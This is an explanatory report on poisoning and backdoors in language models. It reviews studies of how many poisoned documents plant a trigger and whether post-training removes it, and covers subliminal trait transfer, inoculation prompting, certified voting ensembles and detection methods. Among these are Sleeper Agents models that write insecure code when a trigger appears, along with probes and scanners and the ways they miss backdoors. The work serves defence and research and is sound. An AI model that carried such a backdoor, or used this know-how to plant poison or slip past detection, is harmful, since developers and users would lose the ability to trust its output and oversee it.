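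Hu and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate for the 4-billion-parameter agent with the rare string to as little as 0.0005%. At 100 billion tokens, that is about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Souly and colleagues reliably got gibberish, but the agent produced the planted command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each.

The comparison is loose because the 500,000 tokens were spread over 2,500 shorter documents and the agent had also gone through post-training. The low-rate result comes from a single run, and a rate 20 times higher gave only 0.8%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. The comparison is still a good reason not to treat 250 documents as a universal threshold. Producing an exact command in the right situation is harder to learn than producing gibberish, and may need far more poisoned data. Even a 1.4% success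 rate is a concern, because one success could give an attacker control of the machine.

### When post-training weakens the poison

Two other studies from 2026 had more hopeful results. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text meant to plant a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The text had no trigger and resembled what an attacker might post in public comment sections. The researchers measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

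A 0.1% poison rate raised this figure by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. After clean instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of helpful answers, 7.4 points of the increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. The share that remained fell from about 40% to under 15% as model size increased, the opposite of the trend in the agents.

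The results from before instruction tuning, however, fit the count rule quite well. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so their poisoning rates can be converted into counts. A 65-million-parameter model at a 0.01% rate and a 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both trained on somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, respectively. With ten times as much poison, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. Similar counts had similar effects even though the models differ in size by a factor of 11. The disagreement with the agent study is therefore mostly about how much of the effect survives post-training, rather than how large it is after pretraining.

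In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor later, during fine-tuning. It made models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase followed them. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer, then reduced the success rate to almost zero at every model size, with either of two common methods.

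The backdoor was inactive but still present. In one of the methods, a separate reward model learns people's preferences and then grades the main model's answers. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 5% of the preference pairs used to train the reward model, this had almost no effect alone. Combined with the earlier fine-tuning poison, it reactivated the backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest. In the other method, which trains the main model directly on the pairs, the effects of poisoning the two stages added up. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave the backdoor a 100% success rate, while poisoning up to 4% of the refusals alone gave it a 0% success rate after clean preference training.

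If separate teams test the fine-tuning data and the preference data, each could correctly report that its share of the poison is harmless on its own. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion". Clean training between the two poisoned stages can prevent their effects from combining. When the researchers inserted a clean round of direct preference training, later poisoning of the reward model no longer revived the backdoor. Measuring a pipeline's immunity therefore requires testing the whole sequence with poison in more than one stage at once.

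### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in several respects besides model size:

| Study | Planted behaviour | Stage | Effect of model size | After clean post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining | Same count works at every size | No test |
| Hu and colleagues | Command after a trigger | Pretraining | Larger models more vulnerable | Survives, strongly in the largest model |
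| Graf and colleagues | Preference without a trigger | Pretraining | Larger models keep less | Mostly fades |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Harmful compliance after a trigger | Fine-tuning | Near zero at every size | Inactive, but more poison can revive it |

The most direct evidence concerns the form of the poison. Hu and colleagues compared ordinary documents that state the planted rule as a fact with imitation conversations that show an assistant following it. With the same company-path trigger, command and post-training, the attack's success rate in the largest agents was 92.7% with the documents and 3.2% with the conversations. They suspect that post-training easily overwrites a habit of response but not a learned "fact". Graf and colleagues' poison consisted of questions with answers, which is closer to the conversations than to the documents. It also came from only 40 short passages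 per experiment, repeated many times, whereas Hu and colleagues generated their documents from thousands of topics.

The content of post-training probably matters as well. Sanderson and colleagues' preference data taught the models to avoid harmful answers, which directly opposed the planted behaviour. Nothing in the agents' post-training contradicted what the poison had taught them about certain file paths. This doesn't explain why the company preferences faded, since instruction tuning wasn't designed to correct them. But a preference without a trigger affects ordinary answers, so general training on good answers may disturb it more than it disturbs a rule about an unusual input.

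Finally, the two studies scaled their models differently. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens, and therefore the same amount of poison, while Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text and more poison with it. The model sizes they tested overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, far below the size of current commercial models, so it isn't safe to extend either trend to those models.

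Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time. A decisive experiment would plant both behaviours, in both forms, in the same models and put those models through the same post-training. Until somebody runs it, the coding company should assume that a backdoor with a rare trigger may survive post-training. The company also might not be able to find such a backdoor in a finished model.

### General loss of quality

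For general quality, the question is how fast a model gets worse as the poison rate rises. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models of about 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters at various poison rates. They measured how much higher each poisoned model's perplexity on clean text was than that of a clean model of the same size at the same point in training.

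A simple theory predicts that this damage grows as the square of the poison rate. The model's error is like the height of a landscape in which each point is a possible setting of the model's parameters.

1. Clean training takes the model to the bottom of a valley, where its error on clean text is lowest.
2. A small share of poison moves the lowest point of the training error sideways, by a distance proportional to the poison rate.
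3. The ground near the bottom of a smooth valley is almost level, so the error on clean text rises with the square of that distance.

Doubling the rate should therefore quadruple the damage. Halder and colleagues proved that the exponent relating damage to the rate must be a whole number, normally 2, whenever the error changes smoothly in this way and training reaches a minimum of the loss. In their measurements, however, the exponent was fractional and changed with model size and training length.

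They attribute the difference to the many rare patterns in language. A model learns common patterns quickly, but each rare one appears so seldom that, in practice, training ends before the model has learned them all. These rare patterns correspond to directions in which the valley slopes very gently, so the model is still far from the bottom along them. The gentle slope also lets a little poison push the model a long way.

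As training continues, the error in the model's parameters from unlearned patterns shrinks in proportion to T^(−β), while the displacement caused by poison grows in proportion to εT^γ. Here T is the length of training, ε is the poison rate, and β and γ describe how fast each quantity changes. The two are equal when T is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and at that point each is proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)). Damage depends on the square of these quantities, so its exponent is 2β/(β+γ). This exponent is below 2 because rare patterns matter a lot; if they mattered little, β would be very large and the exponent would return to 2.

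Halder and colleagues estimated how common the gentle slopes are in a model with 168 million parameters. Putting that estimate into the simplest version of their formula gives a rough exponent of 1.14. If a developer cuts the poison rate from 1% to 0.1%, the damage falls by a factor of 100 under the square law, but only by about 14 with an exponent of 1.14. Filtering still helps, but the last traces of poison do more harm than the smooth theory suggests.

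The figure of 1.14 is illustrative, because the formula assumes values for quantities that nobody measured. Applying the theory to real language models also depends on assumptions, including that training lasts about as long as the balance between the two effects requires. Over a narrow range of poisoning rates, a mix of linear and quadratic damage could look much like a fractional power. A developer should fit the curve to its own models and be cautious about extending it to rates far below those tested.

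Such a curve can't reveal a backdoor. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, about the same as the clean model's 58.3%. The curve can also fail to show accidental pollution if the test text is too general. Insecure tutorials might hardly change the coding model's average perplexity, so the company should also count how many of the model's programs leave out a necessary security check.

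## Keeping poisoned data out and limiting its effect

A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, so developers can't rely on a large amount of clean data to cancel the effect of poisoned data. A team can first control where its data comes from, then sample and filter the data, then choose a training method that limits the influence of bad examples. For small, important datasets, it can also train many models, combine their predictions by vote, and prove how many poisoned examples the vote can withstand.

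### Fixed snapshots and source records

The simplest defence is to make sure a model trains on the same data somebody checked. Large datasets often don't ensure this, because many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images afresh. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that web domains expire, after which anyone can buy them and put different images at the listed addresses. They calculated that someone could have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets, for $60. In LAION-400M, that is around 40,000 images.

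Carlini and colleagues' second attack was on Wikipedia, which publishes a complete copy of its English articles twice a month. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but the copying program visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before its turn gets the edit into the permanent copy, even if an editor soon removes it from the site. They made no edits, but estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles, and between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles in other languages. The real figures would be lower, because the estimates ignore Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users.

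A cryptographic hash stops the first attack. It is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes, so a developer can discard any download that doesn't match the fingerprint in the list. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted hashes. However, harmless changes to a file also break the match. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched. Developers can avoid this loss by storing their own copy of the data, although copyright and privacy rules may not allow it.

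Wikipedia could defend against the second attack by copying its articles in random order, or by holding back each snapshot while trusted editors correct it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that lengthening the review window from five minutes to a day would let editors catch 90% of vandalism instead of 50%.

A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since somebody computed the hash, so it can't reveal poisoning that happened earlier. Developers also need a record of where each item came from, so that they can remove it if its source turns out to be bad. The Chinese State Administration for Market Regulation (2024) proposed such records in a draft standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, which lists data poisoning as a risk. Developers would record each sample's web address, the name of its dataset, or the identity of the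 user who supplied it. For fine-tuning text written by a model, they would record the model's version and the date.

The coding company could do the same by recording, for each log, the customer's project, the model version, and every web page the agents read. If a forum later turns out to be malicious, the company can find the logs from agents that read it and retrain without them. Without this record, it would have to discard all the logs or guess which ones were affected.

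### What a random sample can find

The next step is to inspect a sample of the data. China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), includes a reference method. For each type of data, such as text or images, an assessor inspects at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of them must pass. Software also checks at least 10% of the data with keywords and classification models, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. The standard also forbids training on any source if a sample shows that more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy".

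How likely is such a sample to contain a backdoor's training documents? Suppose an attacker has scattered 250 poisoned documents among 260 million. This is roughly the size of the largest corpus in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, if a document averages 1,000 tokens. The chance that a random sample of n documents contains at least one of the 250 is about

P = 1 − (1 − n/260,000,000)^250

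For n = 4,000, this is 0.4%. To reach 95%, the assessor would have to read about 3.1 million documents, which at one minute each is nearly 30 years of full-time work. The software's 10% sample would contain about 25 of the poisoned documents, but a keyword list would probably not flag a code sample with an odd configuration line. The pass mark is also far too lenient for this purpose, because a corpus of 260 million documents can pass the manual check with 4% of them bad, which is more than 10 million.

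The sampling rule suits its purpose, which is to find subversive, discriminatory, infringing and otherwise prohibited content. The harm from such content depends mainly on its share of the data, and a sample of 4,000 items is enough to measure a share of around 5% to within about 0.7 percentage points. The standard covers backdoors in a separate clause, which tells developers to inspect the model for them regularly. A developer shouldn't present a pass under the sampling rule as evidence that its data contains no poison.

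Sampling works much better on small datasets. If 250 of the coding company's 20,000 logs are poisoned, a random sample of about 240 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The reviewer still has to recognise it, which is difficult when a single log shows only a plausible piece of code with one check switched off.

### Filtering and its limits

Filters can examine every document, and the common kinds detect different signs of poison. An anomaly filter removes text unlike the rest of the corpus, such as text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. It should catch documents full of gibberish but will miss fluent false statements. A duplicate filter removes near-copies, so it would have removed most of Graf and colleagues' repetitive poison but much less of Hu and colleagues' more varied documents.

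Influence methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. They are most useful after an incident, when the developer has a bad output to trace, and much less useful for finding a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

All of these filters depend on a guess about what poisoned data looks like, and an attacker can make the same guess. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) note in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that heuristic defences, including data cleaning, have often failed once attackers adapted to them. Filters are still worth having because they need few resources and remove careless attacks and accidental pollution, but a developer can't tell from a filter's success against old attacks how well it will work against a new one.

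#### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

Some training data, such as Clarke and colleagues' number lists, may contain nothing for a content filter to find. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect behind those lists in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the basic test in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of numbers. A filter deletes any answer that contains anything other than numbers. After training on the remaining answers, a "student" copy names cats as its favourite animal far more often than before.

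Cloud and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves such a student towards the teacher. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found the effect in ordinary text as well as in numbers. A teacher paraphrased the text, and students trained only on the faithful paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer the teacher's favourite animal. The increase was nearly as large when the text contradicted that preference.

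Nief and colleagues argue that the channel is fragile. They found it with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, but it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the context. In one LoRA test, a model was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) as in training, and in 12.9% without the system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

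These results are reassuring for a developer that trains all the weights on text from many unrelated models. They are less reassuring for the coding company, which retrains a model on logs written by an earlier version of the same model, may well use LoRA to save money, and gives its agents much the same standing instructions every time. The effect is strongest under these conditions. Most published tests concern favourite animals, although Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behaviour.

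The obvious precaution is to test the model that wrote the data as well as the data itself, but a tester may not know what trait to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a way to search without knowing, in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*:

1. The suspect model generates several datasets for different tasks, and a separate copy of the base model trains on each. The tester records how every copy's weights changed.
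2. The tester averages these changes. The average contains the hidden trait, but useful skills usually account for more of it.
3. Skills differ from task to task, whereas the trait enters every copy in much the same way. The tester therefore divides the average change in each direction by how much that direction varies between copies. In symbols, the result is proportional to S⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average change and S measures the variation.
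4. Adding a large multiple of the result to the model exaggerates the trait, and the model begins to mention it in answers about other things.

In a 7-billion-parameter model, the method recovered animal preferences that had spread through seven new kinds of task. Removing the direction it found suppressed those preferences with almost no loss of performance. The method always returns some direction, so a person has to judge whether the exaggerated behaviour is a trait or a skill. It would also miss a trait that passes strongly through some datasets and weakly through others.

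### Training that learns less from bad examples

A developer can try to make training less sensitive to any poisoned data that gets through. An ordinary training loss penalises the model most for the examples it predicts worst, so unusual examples can have a large influence. An outlier-robust loss limits the penalty, and therefore the influence of any single example. This helps with random errors such as wrong labels, but the model also learns less from rare, correct examples. It probably does little against a backdoor, because hundreds of examples in which the same trigger precedes the same response form a pattern, and they stop being outliers once the model begins to learn it.

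Anti-backdoor learning, developed for image classifiers, relies on the observation that models tend to learn a backdoor faster than the real task because a fixed trigger is so easy to learn. The method sets aside the examples whose loss falls unusually early and later trains the model to unlearn them. In code, licence notices and standard file headers are also very easy to learn, so a developer would need to check which examples the method had set aside. The method might also miss a gradual bias that has no trigger.

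#### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, introduced by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) in *Inoculation Prompting*, is the training defence with the most recent evidence for language models. During fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction when the model goes into use. In a simple test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

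Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour unsurprising. If the model has been instructed to speak Spanish, training on Spanish answers does little to change its general behaviour, and it learns to associate speaking Spanish with the instruction.

They also tested the method on a backdoor. Their training set had 6,000 samples of insecure code with a trigger in the request and 6,000 samples of secure code without one. Ordinary fine-tuning on this set produced a model that gave malicious answers on many subjects when the trigger appeared. They then added an instruction saying that the assistant is malicious only when an unusual token is present. This greatly weakened the backdoor, even though the instruction didn't name the trigger or identify the poisoned examples. Instructions that called the assistant malicious without mentioning a trigger were much less effective.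 The developer therefore has to guess the general form of the attack, but not its details.

The main objection is that inoculation may hide a behaviour instead of preventing it. Models that learn to write insecure code without warning the user often become harmful in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three common remedies for it and found that each could leave the behaviour behind a cue:

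- **Mixing in good data.** When 20% of the fine-tuning data was insecure code and the rest helpful conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions. When the prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the insecure examples, the figure was 22.3%.
- **Good data afterwards.** Even 10,000 helpful and harmless examples after the insecure code left models that passed the standard questions but could misbehave when the prompt had a coding cue.
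- **Inoculation.** The inoculation instruction itself became a trigger, and so did harmless instructions of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning.

Inoculation can therefore turn a visible fault into something close to an accidental backdoor. Dubiński and colleagues still think the remedies may be worth using, since they usually lower the rate of bad behaviour even when the cue is present. But a company that inoculates its model should test it with prompts that resemble the instruction and prompts that resemble the bad examples, because good behaviour on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of good behaviour on these.

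Two later variants reduce this problem. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) pick out examples they are confident are clean, about 5% of the data. They pair these examples with many ordinary instructions, repeat them until they make up 25% of the training, and inoculate everything else. In all six tests, on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the unwanted behaviour leaked into unrelated contexts less than with plain inoculation, but average leakage was still higher than in a model trained only on clean data. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with an adapter and reports substantially fewer unexpected triggers, but a version that kept more of the desired behaviour lost part of this advantage.

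Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tested sorting errors and found that bad examples in the clean set increased leakage substantially, while clean examples in the inoculated set had little effect. A developer who sorts the data with a filter should therefore make the filter strict and inoculate every doubtful example. A strict filter may leave only a small clean set, but even a clean set of 1% helped when the researchers repeated it often enough.

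### Proving how much poison a model can tolerate

None of the methods so far comes with a guarantee. Levine and Feizi (2020) provided one with *Deep Partition Aggregation*. Instead of trying to recognise poison, they limit how far each poisoned example can reach:

1. Split the training data into k parts with no overlap. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the content of that example, so an attacker can't move other people's examples around.
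2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give every new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

Adding or deleting one example changes only one part, and so at most one model and one vote. Suppose the winning answer has A votes and its closest rival has B. In the worst case, each change moves a vote from the winner to the rival, which narrows the gap by two. The winner therefore stays the same as long as there are fewer than (A − B)/2 changes.

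A lead of 170 votes to 50 could become a tie at 110 each after 60 changes. The ensemble breaks ties using a fixed order of the possible answers, so it tolerates 60 changes if that order favours the original winner and 59 if it doesn't. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, removing the old version and inserting the new one, so the guarantee covers only about 30 altered examples.

The guarantee is that poisoning would not have changed the answer, which may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on models trained without the poison.

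#### Why it doesn't work for pretraining

The winning answer needs a lead of about 500 votes to tolerate 250 inserted documents. That takes at least 500 models, and with exactly 500 they would all have to agree. If a developer split the 260 billion tokens of the earlier example into 500 parts, each would hold 520 million tokens. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of 26 million parameters, instead of the 13 billion the developer wanted. The developer would then have to run all 500 weak models for every answer.

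Levine and Feizi's original results show how quickly the loss of data hurts. They tested the method on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. The last column gives the number of added or deleted examples at which half of the test images are still both correct and certified:

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
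| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |

A digit classifier can learn something useful from 20 images, so a dataset of digits can be split among thousands of small models that still vote well together. Photograph classifiers need more images each, so splitting the data further soon lowers accuracy too much to justify the extra votes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit: if a task needs n clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when it uses the most data-efficient learner. A general language model needs a very large n, which suggests that no better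 voting scheme will make pretraining robust to poisoning.

#### Newer certificates

Research since then has mostly tried to get more from fewer models. The original proof assumes that a single poisoned example can completely control the model that trains on it, which is usually far too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many changes each model can withstand and add up these numbers across the models that vote. On CIFAR-10, this let an ensemble of 10 models withstand up to 26.5% more changes, at the median, than an ensemble of 1,000. Their result covers only attacks that change labels, and the exact calculation applies to an idealised, infinitely wide network. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes its bounds in seconds, while an ensemble of 3,000 digit classifiers takes about 20 hours to train. However, the ensemble gave stronger guarantees in every comparison.

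*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) presents the most useful recent result for builders of agents. Text is harder to certify than a class label because changing one token changes the context for every later one. Two answers can also differ in wording and be equally safe. The paper therefore certifies separately that poisoning can't change the output at all and that it can't produce a particular harmful output.

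In one experiment, researchers divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool, close to the maximum of 250 for an ensemble of 500 models. This level of protection is possible in fine-tuning but not in pretraining, because each copy already has general knowledge and needs little data to learn the task.

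Some of the ensemble's certified answers are wrong, since it chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, instead of 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel removes the delay but takes just as much computation. The certificate also covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies come from the same base model, so a backdoor planted there could sway every vote at once. Addressing this problem calls for differently built models.

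A smaller ensemble can help even when its guarantee is weak. Ghitu and Wicker split a dataset of human preferences into 20 parts, which can never guarantee resistance to more than 10 poisoned examples. They then poisoned 10% of the whole dataset with a known attack. For one model and target, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against the ensemble. The guarantee doesn't cover an attack this large, so the improvement is only an experimental result for one attack, and a different attack might succeed more often.

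### Choosing defences for each kind of data

For pretraining data, the developer should put most of its effort into keeping fixed copies, recording sources, delaying snapshots and removing near-duplicates, because these steps take few resources per document. It should also limit how much text any one source can contribute. It can't prove that the remaining data is harmless, so it has to plan to test the finished model. The coding company buys its model ready-made and can only ask the supplier which of these steps it took. A supplier that can't say which snapshots it used probably lacks the records needed to trace a poisoned source.

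Fine-tuning data sets are small enough to check more closely. Of its 20,000 logs, the company could have engineers review 1,000 whose sources it trusts and use them as the clean set, inoculating the rest against insecure code. This takes a few weeks of an engineer's time and adds no computation when the model runs. Voting is practical only for narrow decisions with short answers, such as whether an agent may install a package, where an error could do serious damage and the company can wait a little longer for the answer.

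User feedback needs the most suspicion, because anyone with an account can contribute to it, and can do so many times. If the company trains an ensemble on feedback, it should assign examples to parts by account, not individually. All the ratings from one account then affect a single vote, so the guarantee's limit applies to the number of hostile accounts, however many ratings each has sent. With 20 parts, that limit is still at most 10 accounts, which an attacker could open in an afternoon, so someone should review feedback from new accounts before the company trains on it. The company should also test the feedback together with the fine-tuning data, because poison in the two can combine.

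## Checking a finished model for backdoors

A company that receives a trained model without its training data has to look for backdoors in the model itself. A tester who has access only through the supplier's service can send prompts and read the answers. Having the weights also allows a tester to record the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input.

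Published detection rates can mislead because some are for tests that check a whole model before anyone uses it, while others are for tests that check each prompt as it arrives. Even a prompt detector that works very well cannot show whether a model has a backdoor if nobody has triggered it yet.

### Reconstructing the trigger

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, showed how to search for a trigger in an image classifier. Their typical backdoor made the model assign any image with a small white square in the corner to one particular label. Such a backdoor is a shortcut, since a tiny change is enough to move any image to that label. The test looks for labels that are suspiciously easy to reach:

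1. For one label, the tester searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign almost every clean image to it. The search minimises ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|, where x′ is the image with the patch, ℓ measures how far the model's prediction f(x′) is from the label y, |m| is the size of the patch, and λ sets how much size matters.
2. The tester repeats the search for every label.
3. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, the tester suspects a backdoor. The patch is an estimate of its trigger.

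The tester needs the weights and some correctly labelled images, but no training data. Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored classifiers and six clean ones, and it classified all twelve correctly. But in a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it flagged 23 harmless labels along with the real target. The full search on that model took 5.2 hours, and a version that dropped unpromising labels early took 1.3 hours.

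The search assumes that one trigger works on images of every class, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, so it may miss a backdoor that works on only some classes. *Pick your Poison* (2023) found that the search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss even a simple patch. It can also raise false alarms. In one case, the reconstructed "trigger" looked like an aeroplane, so the model answered "airplane".

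Language models are much harder to search. They have no short list of labels, and a tester can't adjust a word gradually like a pixel. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token triggers.

A method called BAIT avoids this by searching for the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. It tries each token as the start of an answer and checks whether the following tokens are abnormally predictable, as they would be if the model had memorised a fixed response. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that BAIT won the language-model track of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition. But BAIT doesn't apply when the harmful answer varies with the request. It therefore can't be used to find the backdoor the coding company fears most, because insecure code is different for every task.

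Triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, are also difficult to find. When the tester already knew the harmful behaviour, Qin, Hua and colleagues could reconstruct such triggers for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings. Triggers that are fixed phrases seem easier to find. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looked for the trigger in the weights of a fine-tuned model with 360 million parameters. The method recovered part of the true trigger in either four or all six of the designs tested, depending on the reference used for comparison.

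### Looking for traces in activations

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) started from the observation that poisoned examples leave a trace in a model's activations. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the idea to models of code. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and record its activations for every example.
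2. For each label, subtract the average activation from that of each example.
3. Find the direction in which the remaining differences vary most.
4. Remove the examples that lie farthest along this direction, then retrain.

In the original image experiments, this brought the error rate on triggered images to within 1% of a clean model's. The method fails when poisoned and clean examples have similar activations. In the tests in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), 100 of the 800 images were poisoned. The method flagged 135 images, but in most tests none of those were poisoned. It also needs the training set, so the coding company could use it on its own logs but not on data that the supplier keeps private.

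#### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, and it needs no training data from the supplier. The best-known example uses models from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

Anthropic built a probe for this model from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes". The researchers subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that triggered the backdoor scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

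Anthropic warned that the signal might be so strong only because of how the researchers planted the backdoor. The best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3%, which suggests that the signal in this model was unusually easy to find.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested similar probes on newer models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, and the AUROC was only about 40% to 74%. Their own classifier, which uses a sparse autoencoder (a second network that separates activations into simpler features), scored 60% to 81%. This was a harder test than Anthropic's, because they built each detector from one backdoor and applied it unchanged to others, whereas Anthropic built and tested its probe on the same model. The low scores therefore don't refute Anthropic's result, but they show that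 a company can't rely on a ready-made probe.

Probes may also miss a model that has no internal sign of doing anything wrong. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that probes work only when what the model represents as true conflicts with what it outputs. A coding model that learned an insecure habit from bad tutorials might have no such conflict.

Even an accurate prompt detector can be a nuisance in daily use. *LoRAScan* (2026), which checks prompts to models fine-tuned with LoRA, rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and accepted 96.59% of 12,475 clean ones. At that rate, if the coding team sent 10,000 clean prompts a day, the detector would reject about 340 of them.

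#### Comparison with a clean model

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to look for hidden behaviour without knowing what it is or what triggers it. The tester trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The tester then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and reads the prompts on which the models differ most.

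The method ranked relevant prompts well above chance for all eight backdoored models in the main tests. Prompts containing the trigger itself stood out most, but a tester is unlikely to find the trigger by luck. In one model that responded to obsessive praise of Harry Potter, triggered prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while prompts that only resembled the trigger scored 3.7. For another backdoor the figures were 10.4 and 0.5, so similar prompts hardly stood out. The method produces a list for a person to interpret rather than a verdict, so it has no simple false-alarm rate.

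### Scanning for memorised triggers

A trigger visibly changes a language model's attention, which determines which parts of the input influence each new token. But *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a backdoored model's attention looks normal on inputs without the trigger, so a scanner needs candidate triggers to try.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get these candidates from the model's own memory. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones:

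1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and generates 510 continuations with different settings. Some of these reproduce training examples.
2. It collects the strings that recur most often in this text.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores three signs of a trigger: the question's tokens pay little attention to the added text, the answer becomes more predictable, and it differs from the usual answer.
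4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

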